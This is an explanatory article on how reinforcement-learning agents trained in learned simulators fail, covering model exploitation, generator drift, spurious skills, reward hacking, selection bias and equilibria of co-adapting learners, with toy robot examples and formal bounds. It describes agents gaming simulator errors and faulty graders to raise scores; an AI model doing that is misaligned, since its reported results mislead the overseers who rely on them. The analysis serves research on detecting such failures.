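# Failure modes when a learned simulator and a learning agent adapt to each other during training

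## How an agent is trained inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. The system being trained, called the agent, can practise on these predictions instead of in a real environment. For example, a robot's controller can practise without a physical room, and a program that operates websites can practise without live pages. The agent learns through reinforcement learning, which means it improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Training inside a learned simulator is cheap and often works. But the simulator is only an approximation, and training favours any behaviour that scores well in it, including behaviour that does so because the approximation is wrong. In many recent systems the simulator also changes in response to the agent, and the two can then adapt to each other so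 that scores rise while real ability does not.

### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a room to a door in the opposite wall, with a table in between. The agent is the system being trained, here the robot's controller. The state describes the situation at one moment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of variables that, together with all later control inputs, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of what happened earlier. The robot's state consists of its position, heading and speed, and the table's position. How much detail the state needs depends on its purpose. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic, but the designers of a racing car also have to model tyres and suspension. A robot seldom has direct access to its full state. Its camera supplies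 an observation, and the controller must infer the rest of the state from it.

An action is one command to the wheels, sent once a second, for example. The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes, often by giving each action a probability. The transition model, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. It uses probabilities because the wheels can slip. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. Here it is 1 when the agent reaches the door and 0 otherwise.

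The return adds up these rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a robot that reaches the door at step 20 earns 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, and one that arrives at step 12 earns about 0.54, so the discount favours the faster route. A policy's value is its average return over many rollouts, which are sequences of steps produced by following the policy. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a rollout or a plan reaches. With discounting, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), here 20 steps, though later rewards still count.

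*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines an environment as everything in a decision problem except the reward, and a task as everything except the transition model. A learned simulator replaces the transition model and leaves the task unchanged, although in practice many simulators also predict the reward. A policy therefore has an imagined return, earned in the simulator, and a real return, earned in the real environment.

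### How engineers fit the simulator, and where it goes wrong

The simulator is a network trained on recorded transitions, in each of which the robot was in state s, took action a and ended up in state s′. Engineers adjust the network's weights until its prediction m(s, a) is close to the recorded s′ on average. *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) treats this as regression, which means fitting a curve to data. In the simplest version, training minimises the sum of squared errors ‖m(s, a) − s′‖² over all the recorded transitions, and a second predictor learns the reward in the same way. When the outcome is partly random, the network outputs a probability distribution, and training raises the probability of the state that actually followed. Camera images need an extra stage. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) first compressed each video frame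 into a short vector and then trained a second network to predict the next vector. Text doesn't need this stage, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that take a state and an action and return the resulting webpage, terminal output or user's reply in words.

The sum includes only recorded transitions. If the robot never touched the table during recording, no term in the sum constrains what the network predicts for contact with it. The network still makes a prediction by extrapolating from open floor, where driving forward always moves the robot forward, so the simulated robot may pass straight through the table. Unless the designers add an estimate of uncertainty, this prediction looks the same as a well-founded one.

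A learned simulator can still serve the agent poorly when data are plentiful. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a network of limited capacity may use that capacity on background pixels, because predicting the background reduces the average error more than predicting a small moving object does. Yet control may depend on the small object. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch, because the simulator is trained to predict accurately but the agent uses it to choose actions.

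Errors also accumulate. During fitting, the simulator usually predicts one step ahead from a real recorded state, but during practice it runs autoregressively, using each prediction as the input to the next. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) calls the first mode closed-loop, since real data correct the model at every step, and the second open-loop. If each step adds 1 cm of error to the robot's position and the dynamics enlarge any existing error by 10%, the error after k steps is (1.1ᵏ − 1)/0.1 cm. That is about 57 cm after 20 steps, compared with 20 cm if the errors merely added up. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes this exponential growth as a persistent difficulty across the main families of learned simulators. Schiewer and colleagues put the longest sensible rollout for the type they used at around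 15 to 20 steps, depending on the environment.

The other general difficulty is distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use. The recordings come from one policy, but training produces a different one, which steers the robot into different places. A robot driven at random stays near the wall where it started, while a half-trained one spends its time close to the table, where there are few recordings. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing such systems, reports that planning success fell sharply for most models under even mild visual changes. In one of its tests, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a low average error is only weak evidence that plans will succeed. Error accumulation and distribution shift also worsen each other, because a rollout that has drifted off course soon reaches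 states that no recording covers, where the next error is likely to be larger.

### Why people accept the risk

Practice in the real world is slow. A million crossings at 20 seconds each would take one robot nearly eight months of nonstop driving, and the robot would wear out before finishing. Real practice can also be expensive, as when every trial needs a live website or a paid service, and dangerous, as when the learner is a car. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of rehearsing in a model to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that animals carry "working models" of the world and try out actions on them first.

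Another advantage of using a neural network as the simulator is that it is differentiable, so a training algorithm can compute how a small change in the policy would change the predicted reward and adjust the policy to increase it. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as highly efficient but more vulnerable to the model's errors. This is expected, because the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward even when the prediction is wrong.

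*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) states that the ease of generating data with a learned simulator has to be weighed against the bias of that data. The trade-off is worse for dangerous tasks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never occur in a fixed body of training data. The simulator is then least accurate on the collisions and breakdowns that made real practice unattractive.

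### Three training loops

In the simplest arrangement, which Ha and Schmidhuber used, the simulator is frozen and only the agent learns.

1. Run some policy in the real environment, often a random one, and record the results.
2. Fit the simulator to the recordings, then stop changing it.
3. Train the agent inside the simulator, adjusting its policy to raise the imagined return.
4. Put the finished policy into the real environment and measure the real return.

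The procedure uses the real environment only in its first and last steps. Errors the simulator learns in step 2 remain throughout step 3, however long the agent trains. In a simulated shooting game, Ha and Schmidhuber's own early agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing.

Recordings of random actions are enough only for easy tasks. In harder tasks, the agent cannot reach much of the environment until it has some skill, so Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly refitting the simulator to data that the agent collects.

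1. Start with an untrained simulator and an untrained policy.
2. Run the current policy in the real environment and add the results to the store.
3. Refit the simulator on the store, and train the policy inside it.
4. Return to step 2 until the agent performs the task well enough.

The pattern goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of the early 1990s, which joined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one cycle. In a popular refinement by Janner and colleagues, short rollouts branch off from real recorded states, so errors have little time to grow. The store of recorded states then determines where the simulator is accurate and also supplies the starting points for practice, as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains. Recent systems also co-train web agents with simulators of websites.

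Refitting corrects some errors much better than others. If the simulated robot can drive through the table, the real robot will try the same and get stuck, and the new recordings will show the error at that spot. Schiewer and colleagues describe this repair, and add that the model may stay wrong wherever the agent seldom or never goes. Overly pessimistic predictions can therefore last longer than overly optimistic ones. If the simulator wrongly predicts a dead end behind the table, the agent has no reason to drive there, so it never collects the data that would correct the error.

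The last arrangement adds a generator, a model that creates the tasks, levels or worlds the agent trains on. The generator's reward depends on the agent's results.

1. The generator proposes a batch of tasks, for instance furniture layouts for the room.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, and a grader scores the attempts.
3. A formula converts those scores into a reward for the generator.
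4. The training algorithm updates the agent on its own scores and the generator on its reward, and the cycle repeats.

The generator's reward is meant to keep tasks near the edge of the agent's ability. One simple formula sets the generator's reward to 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the agent's success rate. The generator gets nothing for a layout that the robot always or never crosses, and the full reward for one that it crosses half the time. Other formulas use regret, the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the return the agent gets there. Designers can rarely compute the best achievable return, so they substitute an estimate, such as the score of a stronger reference agent. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists generators of both kinds, along with some that turn an agent's failed attempts into new tasks.

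None of these four steps requires the target environment, so a designer can run the cycle indefinitely without a real trial, which is much of its appeal. The designer has to add any contact with something outside the cycle deliberately. One such addition is grounding, which ties a reward or a check to something the learners cannot change, such as real trials or executed code. Another is a data gate, which filters generated tasks before they enter the training data.

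A simulator predicts dynamics, such as where a robot will be one second after a given wheel command in a given room, while a generator chooses the room. A generator can supply rooms to a hand-written physics engine whose dynamics are correct, and a simulator can run a fixed list of tasks without a generator. The two roles are harder to separate in language-model systems. Li and colleagues describe one in which a single pass of a language model writes the user's request, the calls to software tools and the tools' replies, so the same network produces both the task and the world's response to it.

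### Three failures

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well because the simulator is wrong in its favour. In the example, the route around the table takes 20 steps and earns 0.36 in both the simulator and the room. The route through the table takes 12 steps and earns 0.54 in the simulator, but nothing in the room. Training on imagined return selects the route through the table. This happens without any intent to cheat, because training searches for high scores and some high scores are errors. A more thorough search finds more of these errors. Exploitation can arise with a frozen simulator, where it persists, or with a refitted one, where new data tend to remove it after it appears. It can arise with a generator only if a learned simulator also supplies the dynamics of the generated worlds.

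Generator drift is a change during training in what the generator produces, driven by the learner's scores rather than the target environment. It can occur only when the generator's reward depends on the agent's results. Under the formula above, a room whose door opens on a coin flip keeps the success rate at one half however long the robot trains, so the generator gets the full reward while the robot learns nothing. If the formula instead rewards the agent's success, the generator may produce emptier rooms, and a rising success rate will then reflect the lack of furniture rather than the robot's skill. Zong and colleagues name related dangers, including a loss of diversity in the system's output and overfitting to a training partner.

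A spurious skill is a competence measured in training that depends on a simulator error, a faulty task or a faulty grader. All three loops can produce one. A robot that "crosses the room in 12 steps" by driving at the table has a spurious skill. So does a robot that has learned to turn and face the door from close up because its grader counts a crossing as complete once the door fills the camera image. By contrast, a robot that crosses wooden floors but fails on carpet has a real but narrow skill, because its performance on wood did not depend on an error.

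Ordinary reward misspecification, often called reward hacking, is a separate problem from model exploitation. Model exploitation involves a difference between the true and learned transition models under one reward function, whereas reward hacking involves a difference between the reward function the designers wrote and the one they meant, under one transition model. Suppose the designers reward the robot for every second it spends within a metre of the door. It will stay beside the door in both the simulator and the real room. Its imagined and real returns agree, so a better simulator would not change its behaviour. When the robot drives at the table, the two returns differ even though the reward function is the same. Comparing the returns is therefore the basic diagnostic, provided that the same trustworthy scorer produces both. That condition can fail in language-model training, where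 Li and colleagues report that one model sometimes both simulates the environment and calculates the reward.

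## Theory: why optimising in an imperfect simulator can reverse the ranking of policies

Training in a simulator effectively compares many policies by imagined return and keeps those that score best. This selection inflates the winner's score even when the simulator's errors favour no particular policy. When the errors depend on what a policy does, selection can also rank a worse policy above a better one.

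### Why the best-looking policy is overrated

Suppose ten policies all bring the wheeled robot to the door at step 20, so each has a real return of 0.36. The simulator scores each one with its own random error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The engineer keeps the policy with the highest score, which probably has a positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business decisions. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces its figures for normally distributed errors, which show that the winner is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. The best-scoring of the ten policies therefore scores about 0.51 on average, although its real return is 0.36. For sixteen candidates, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026)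 gives a constant of 1.77. The winner would then score about 0.54, as much as a policy that really reaches the door at step 12.

The general proof compares the policy with the highest score to the truly best policy. The top scorer's score is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error (score minus true value) is at least as large. Which policy is truly best does not depend on the scores, so that policy's error averages zero. The top scorer's error must therefore average zero or more.

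The effect is weaker when the options' true values are further apart, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007. It is also weaker when the options share the same errors. If the simulated wheels are slightly too fast for every policy, all the scores rise together and no policy gains an advantage.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version for robot controllers, called simulation optimisation bias. They train on a physics simulator whose masses, friction coefficients and other parameters vary at random. Let ξ be one draw of these parameters, that is, one simulated world, and let J(θ, ξ) be the return in that world of a policy with settings θ. Training sees only the average over n sampled worlds, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

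b = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0.

The first term is the score the trainer expects to see after choosing the best policy for the sampled worlds. The second is the best average score any one policy can achieve over all possible worlds. The difference is never negative, because the trainer can tailor the policy to each sample.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult that may be on Mars or Venus, and an operator who must set its spring without knowing which. In a simplified version, one setting scores 1 on Mars and 0 on Venus, and the other does the reverse. If the planets are equally likely, each setting scores 0.5 on average. An operator who samples only one planet picks the setting that suits it and estimates an average score of 1, which is 0.5 too high. The average overestimate falls to 0.25 with two samples and about 0.19 with four. Muratore and colleagues prove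 that the expected bias never increases with the number of sampled worlds.

Larger samples help in other settings too. Hu and Tang studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

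But a larger sample removes only the random part of the error. If a learned simulator lets the robot pass through the table, it does so in every rollout, and running more rollouts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such systematic errors can be. They built an artificial version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods, which use fitted models both to choose the assignment and to predict its results, predicted employment gains of around 60%. Scoring the chosen policy with a second model fitted on separate data can also fail, because both models can be biased in the same direction where data are scarce. They constructed examples in which this happens even though the models are accurate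 on the historical data. Checking a policy in a second simulator of the same design carries the same risk.

### The simulation lemma

Selection bias is an average over many possible errors, whereas the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in any single policy's score. If a simulator's one-step predictions are nearly right for every action in every state, then every policy's imagined return is close to its real return. The bound on the difference grows with roughly the square of the effective horizon.

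To state it in symbols, let δ be the worst-case model error: the largest amount of probability, over all states and actions, that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. A δ of 0.01 means that it never misplaces more than 1% of the probability in a single step. Let ρ be the largest error in the predicted reward, with rewards between 0 and 1. If V is a policy's real value and V̂ its imagined value, then

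|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because the simulator can mispredict the next state at each of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each such error can spoil all later rewards, which are worth up to 1/(1 − γ) in total. A reward error affects only the step on which it occurs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less serious than next-state errors.

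Lobel and Parr (2024) showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the simulation lemma's standard bound counts some errors more than once. The bound assumes that the simulator misplaces a new share of probability at every step, even when earlier errors have already misplaced much of that probability. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the transition term is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100.

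Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and simulated futures still share. At each step they keep at least a fraction 1 − δ of what they shared before, so after t steps they share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Only the rest can contribute to the error. Adding up the discounted steps, with no reward error, gives a maximum difference of

B = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

In the same example, B is about 83. No general bound based on δ alone can be smaller, because Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of environments whose values differ by exactly B.

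The lemma compares one policy in two environments, and it can also be used to bound how much performance is lost by training in the simulator. The policy that is best in the real environment scores at most B lower in the simulator. If training finds the simulator's optimum, the policy it selects scores at least as well there as the best real policy does. The selected policy then scores at most B lower in the real environment than in the simulator, so its real score is at most 2B below that of the best policy.

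In practice, δ is hard to measure. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that fitting reduces the error on recorded data, whereas the lemma needs the largest error over all states and actions. The survey also gives a version that uses the average error on the recorded data, plus a term for how much the policy being evaluated differs from the one that collected the data. Training changes the policy, so this second term can grow while the average error stays small. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that such bounds are already tight, so improvements must come from the simulator's learning objective and not from better analysis.

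### When the simulator prefers the wrong policy

A bound on the score's error leaves the ranking open. A simulator that overrated every policy by exactly the same amount would be inaccurate but harmless, because training would still choose the right policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, therefore defines exploitation by the ranking. A real transition model and a simulated one are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

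J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π),

where J is a policy's value under the given model. The robot's routes around and through the table are such a pair.

The main theorem states that a pair of models is exploitable if neither model is trivial, the two are not equivalent, and the set of policies contains an open subset. A model is trivial if all policies have the same value under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The set contains an open subset if, for at least one policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities produces another policy in the set.

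A simulator can satisfy the definition without an error as crude as letting the robot drive through a table. Suppose the robot's policy has two adjustable probabilities, one for slowing down near the table and one for turning early. Near the current policy, the real value rises by 2 for each unit added to the first probability and by 1 for each unit added to the second. In the simulator, these rates are swapped. It still correctly predicts that raising either probability helps. But if training raises the probability of turning early by 0.01 and lowers the probability of slowing down by 0.01, the imagined value rises by 0.01 and the real value falls by 0.01, so the simulator ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order.

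The proof generalises this example. The rates of change form a vector, the gradient, which points in the direction where the value rises fastest.

1. In a finite problem, a policy's value solves a set of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the action probabilities. The value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities. Such a function has a gradient at every policy that gives each action some probability, and its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere else.
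2. Compare the real and imagined gradients at a policy in the open subset. If they point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step back give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders.
3. The only remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the region, wherever neither is zero. The rigidity described in step 1 extends this agreement to the whole space of policies. A path of constant real value then connects any two policies of equal real value, and the imagined value also stays constant along it. It follows that the imagined value depends only on the real value and rises with it. The two models then rank all policies identically, which contradicts the assumption that they are not equivalent.

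Reversals can occur among good policies as well as among bad ones that training would discard. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, because both sets contain open subsets. How much this matters depends on whether the margin is measured in the real environment or in the simulator. If it is measured in the real environment, two policies within 0.1 of the best differ by at most 0.1 in real value, so a reversal between them does little harm. But training can observe only the margin in the simulator. That margin limits the difference in imagined value, while the difference in real value may be large.

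### Finite policy sets and reward hacking

The definition copies one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proposed for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if, in one fixed environment, some policy is better than another under the first function but worse under the second. They had already proved the main theorem's counterpart for rewards, which states that if the policy set contains an open subset, two reward functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent must be hackable. The gradient argument covers this result as a special case because it applies to two value functions whether they differ in their rewards or in their transitions.

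An imperfect reward function can avoid such reversals if designers restrict the agent to a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such set, there is a non-trivial reward function whose ranking differs from the true one only by creating or breaking ties, so it never reverses a strict preference. In their example, a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom ranks some unequal outcomes as equal but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic does reverse a preference, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. The general proof changes the reward function gradually until some pair of policies is about to swap places, and stops where they tie. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this proof needs one more condition, which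 excludes a degenerate arrangement of the policies, but they regard the correction as minor.

The same method does not work for transition models. A policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, which designers can set to any numbers. But it depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a two-state task with three policies in which the guarantee fails. One policy earns 1 at every step, another always earns 0, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Since the starting state is random, the third policy ranks between the other two under every possible transition model, so no safe simulator with a different ranking exists.

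This result is weaker than it may appear. In that task, no simulator can mislead anyone, however inaccurate it is. The result removes only the guarantee that a harmless but different simulator exists, and engineers don't need the simulator to be different. The simulation lemma is more useful to them because it guarantees that, in a finite set of policies, the simulator correctly ranks any two whose real values differ by more than 2B. This can help a team use a simulator to choose among five clearly different controllers. It helps much less with training, because even a problem with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, many of them nearly equal in value.

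Model exploitation and reward hacking also have a formal connection, in one direction only. Every case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. For any two policies that the simulator ranks wrongly, Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a false reward function by counting how often, with discounting, each policy takes each action in each state of the real environment, and subtracting the better policy's counts from the worse one's. Under that reward, the worse policy scores higher in the real environment too.

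Some reversals caused by a wrong reward cannot be reproduced by an error in the transition model. Suppose the reward depends only on the command the robot issues, and the designers reward "turn left" when they meant to reward "turn right". A policy that always turns left then scores higher than one that always turns right, although the designers intended the opposite. An error in the transition model could not change this ranking, because neither policy's return depends on where the robot ends up. The construction also does not show that the two failures have the same cause. The matching reward is derived from a reversal that someone has already found, so checking the designers' actual reward function would not reveal the simulator's error.

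### How far ahead a simulator can be trusted

Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a graded version. Let ε be the tolerated reversal. Two models are ε-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the simulator prefers the other by more than ε. Such a disagreement requires the two policies' scoring errors to add up to more than 2ε. The tight simulation lemma limits each error to B, so no disagreement of this size can exist as long as B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) gives the safe horizon

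H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε = 1 (the most a policy can earn in one step), and δ = 0.01. The square root is then 20, and the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate (δ = 0.0001) raises the safe horizon only to 101 steps.

A two-state example shows that the formula cannot be improved. A robot receives a reward of 1 per step while it stands on a platform and nothing after it falls off. In reality, action A is safe and action B makes the robot fall with probability 0.01, but the simulator swaps the two actions' effects. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A is worth 11 in reality and always choosing B is worth 10, so A is better by 1 in reality and worse by 1 in the simulator. Both gaps would be larger at any longer horizon.

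The safe horizon grows only from 11 to 101 steps partly because ε is held fixed. A reversal of 1 is about 9% of the maximum return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at 101. If the designer tolerates a reversal of 9% of the maximum return in both cases, the hundredfold gain in accuracy extends the safe horizon from 11 to 1,001 steps, almost in proportion.

The formula agrees with earlier work on planning. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, showed that when a model is learned from limited data, planning with a horizon shorter than the task's own can give a better policy. Similar reasoning supports the common remedy of using short rollouts.

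### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists somewhere in the policy set, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues make the same reservation about their own result, and call hackability far from a guarantee of hacking. Selection bias gives some reason to expect training to find such a pair, since it selects policies with high scores, which favours overrated ones. Experiments are needed to establish how often training ends with the worse policy of a reversed pair.

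The theorem also does not determine how large the reversal is. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random transition models for exploitable examples in a three-state problem where the maximum return was 10. In one example, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a guaranteed limit of 8.79. In another, δ was only 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. The less accurate simulator produced the smaller reversal, so the location of an error can matter more than its size.

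The mathematics also assumes finite numbers of states and actions and an agent that observes the full state. A robot with a camera meets none of these assumptions exactly. Suppose a simulator predicts a single next position for the robot and is always 1 cm off. It then puts all its probability on a state that does not occur, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, even though a 1 cm error may be harmless. A bound for such systems would have to measure how far off the predictions are, and Lobel and Parr point to related work that does this for smooth dynamics.

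Even a large neural network may have fewer adjustable weights than the problem has independent action probabilities. It then cannot vary all of those probabilities freely, so its set of policies contains no open subset and the theorem does not apply directly. Reversals can still occur, as in the example of the route through the table, which compares only two policies. All of these results hold for one fixed simulator, but in many systems the simulator changes while the agent trains.

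## Theory: where two adapting learners can settle

When engineers refit the simulator on data the agent collects, each learner changes what the other learns from. This loop can settle on a good policy, settle on a poor one, or never settle.

### Two routes to the door

Suppose the robot can pass the table on the left or on the right. The left route takes 20 steps and earns a return of 0.36. The right route takes 12 steps and earns 0.54. In each round, the agent takes the route with the higher predicted return, and refitting the simulator then corrects the prediction for that route only.

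In one case the simulator overrates the left route, predicting 8 steps, and in the other it underrates the right route, predicting 30 steps.

| Starting error | Round | Predicted return, left | Predicted return, right | Route taken | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left overrated | 1 | 0.66 | 0.54 | left | 0.36 |
| Left overrated | 2 | 0.36 | 0.54 | right | 0.54 |
| Right underrated | 1 | 0.36 | 0.21 | left | 0.36 |
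| Right underrated | 2 | 0.36 | 0.21 | left | 0.36 |

One round of refitting corrects the overestimate. The underestimate remains, like the wrongly predicted dead end behind the table, because the agent never goes there. The robot loses 0.18 on every crossing, however many rounds follow. The usual checks don't reveal the loss, because the simulator predicts every new recording correctly and the imagined and real returns agree at 0.36.

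The same reasoning applies to any number of routes. Once the loop has settled, the simulator scores the chosen route correctly and scores no other route higher. If another route is actually better, the simulator must be underrating it. The simulator can also still overrate some routes, but only if their inflated scores are too low for the agent to choose them, so these errors do no harm.

This argument assumes that data from one route do not change the prediction for the other. In a neural network the two predictions share weights, so correcting the prediction for the left route may improve or worsen the prediction for the right.

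### Stable but wrong

Game theorists call this kind of resting point a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs, so beliefs about situations that never arise may be false. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each strategy must be a best response to what the other players actually do. If the simulator's predictions count as the robot's beliefs, the robot that always goes left is in a self-confirming equilibrium.

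*Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a similar resting point for predictive models that influence their own data, as a traffic forecast does when drivers act on it. Let θ be the model's weights, D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when the model is in use, and ℓ the prediction loss. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ*)} [ℓ(z; θ)].

In other words, refitting the model on the data that results from using it returns the same model. For a learned simulator, D(θ) consists of the transitions that a policy trained in it generates in the real environment.

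Repeated refitting converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and the data change little enough when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never converge. The condition on the data is hard to meet with simulators, because when two routes have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the simulator can switch the agent from one to the other and replace all the data.

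A variant of the example has no stable simulator. The right-hand route leads through a narrow gap on a sloping floor, where the robot drifts 2 cm sideways per step and gets stuck. There is no drift on the left-hand route. The simulator is so small that it has only one drift figure for the whole room. If the figure is below 1 cm, the simulator predicts that the robot will fit through the gap, so the agent goes right and records a drift of 2 cm. If the figure is above 1 cm, the agent goes left and records no drift. Refitting the simulator on only the latest recordings therefore makes the robot alternate between the two routes forever.

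*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. The result holds however the data respond to the models, provided the learning algorithm is no-regret, meaning that the gap between its average loss and that of the best single model chosen in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In the example, a stable mixture alternates between drift figures just below and just above 1 cm. Half the recordings then come from each route, so the average drift is 1 cm and both figures fit almost as well as possible. The robot still gets stuck on half its crossings, because stability depends on how well the models predict the data, not on the robot's return.

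Results for neural networks are mixed. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines stability by a network's predictions instead of its weights, and the synthesis *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that repeated refitting can reach this kind of stability. The synthesis also describes a regularised version that limits how much the model changes between rounds.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal. They propose directly minimising the performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that results from using it. This would not help the robot that always goes left, because its simulator already predicts that data perfectly and so has the lowest possible performative risk.

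### Refitting with deliberate exploration

Some data must therefore come from places that the current policy avoids. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) refit the simulator in rounds, taking half of each round's new transitions from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations. They train the simulator only to predict all the transitions collected so far accurately, and a planner then computes a good policy for the updated simulator.

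Their guarantee compares the best policy from any round, π̂, with any other policy π′:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + cH(ε_model + ε_regret).

J is the total real cost. ε_plan is how far, on average, the planner's policies fall short of π′ inside the simulators. ε_model is the error of the best available simulator on all the collected data. ε_regret is the extra error from learning round by round, and it tends to zero. For costs between 0 and 1, H is γ/(1 − γ)², the squared horizon factor from the simulation lemma.

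The factor c measures how well the exploration data cover the actions π′ takes. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often π′ takes an action in a state to how often the exploration data include that action in that state. If π′ always takes the right-hand route and one in ten exploratory crossings does so, c is about 10. If no exploratory crossing takes that route, c is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

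When engineers collect all the data in advance, the corresponding bound contains a second ratio, for the policy that training will produce. That ratio can be very large, because the policy may exploit a region with almost no data. Refitting on data from each new policy removes it. The ratio for π′ remains, so although the new data takes care of overrated routes, the theorem still assumes that the exploration source covers the underrated ones.

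Exploratory transitions must make up a large share of the data because a simulator of limited capacity cannot fit everything. If they were rare, the best fit would predict them less accurately in exchange for slightly better predictions along the current route. Ross and Bagnell saw a related effect when they trained controllers for a simulated helicopter. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which used expert demonstrations only in the first round, improved and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the lack of later exploration. Their own method learned to hover well with all three exploration sources they tried, whereas fitting once on data collected in advance worked with only one source in each hovering test.

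The guarantee is weaker for large networks, because the known no-regret algorithms require a convex loss and a network's loss is not convex in its weights. The guarantee also covers the best policy in the sequence, or a random mixture of all the policies, but not necessarily the last one. Even when the guarantee holds, training can still fail if no available simulator fits the combined data, as with the single drift figure.

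### Which learner moves first

The order and speed of the updates affect whether the loop settles. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) describe refitting as a two-player game in which the policy maximises imagined return and the simulator minimises its prediction error on the data the policy collects.

Suppose the simulator's error on those data is at most ε_M and the policy is within ε_π of the best possible imagined return. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's real return then falls short of the best real return by at most

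ε_π + 2γ√ε_M/(1 − γ)² + 2D/(1 − γ).

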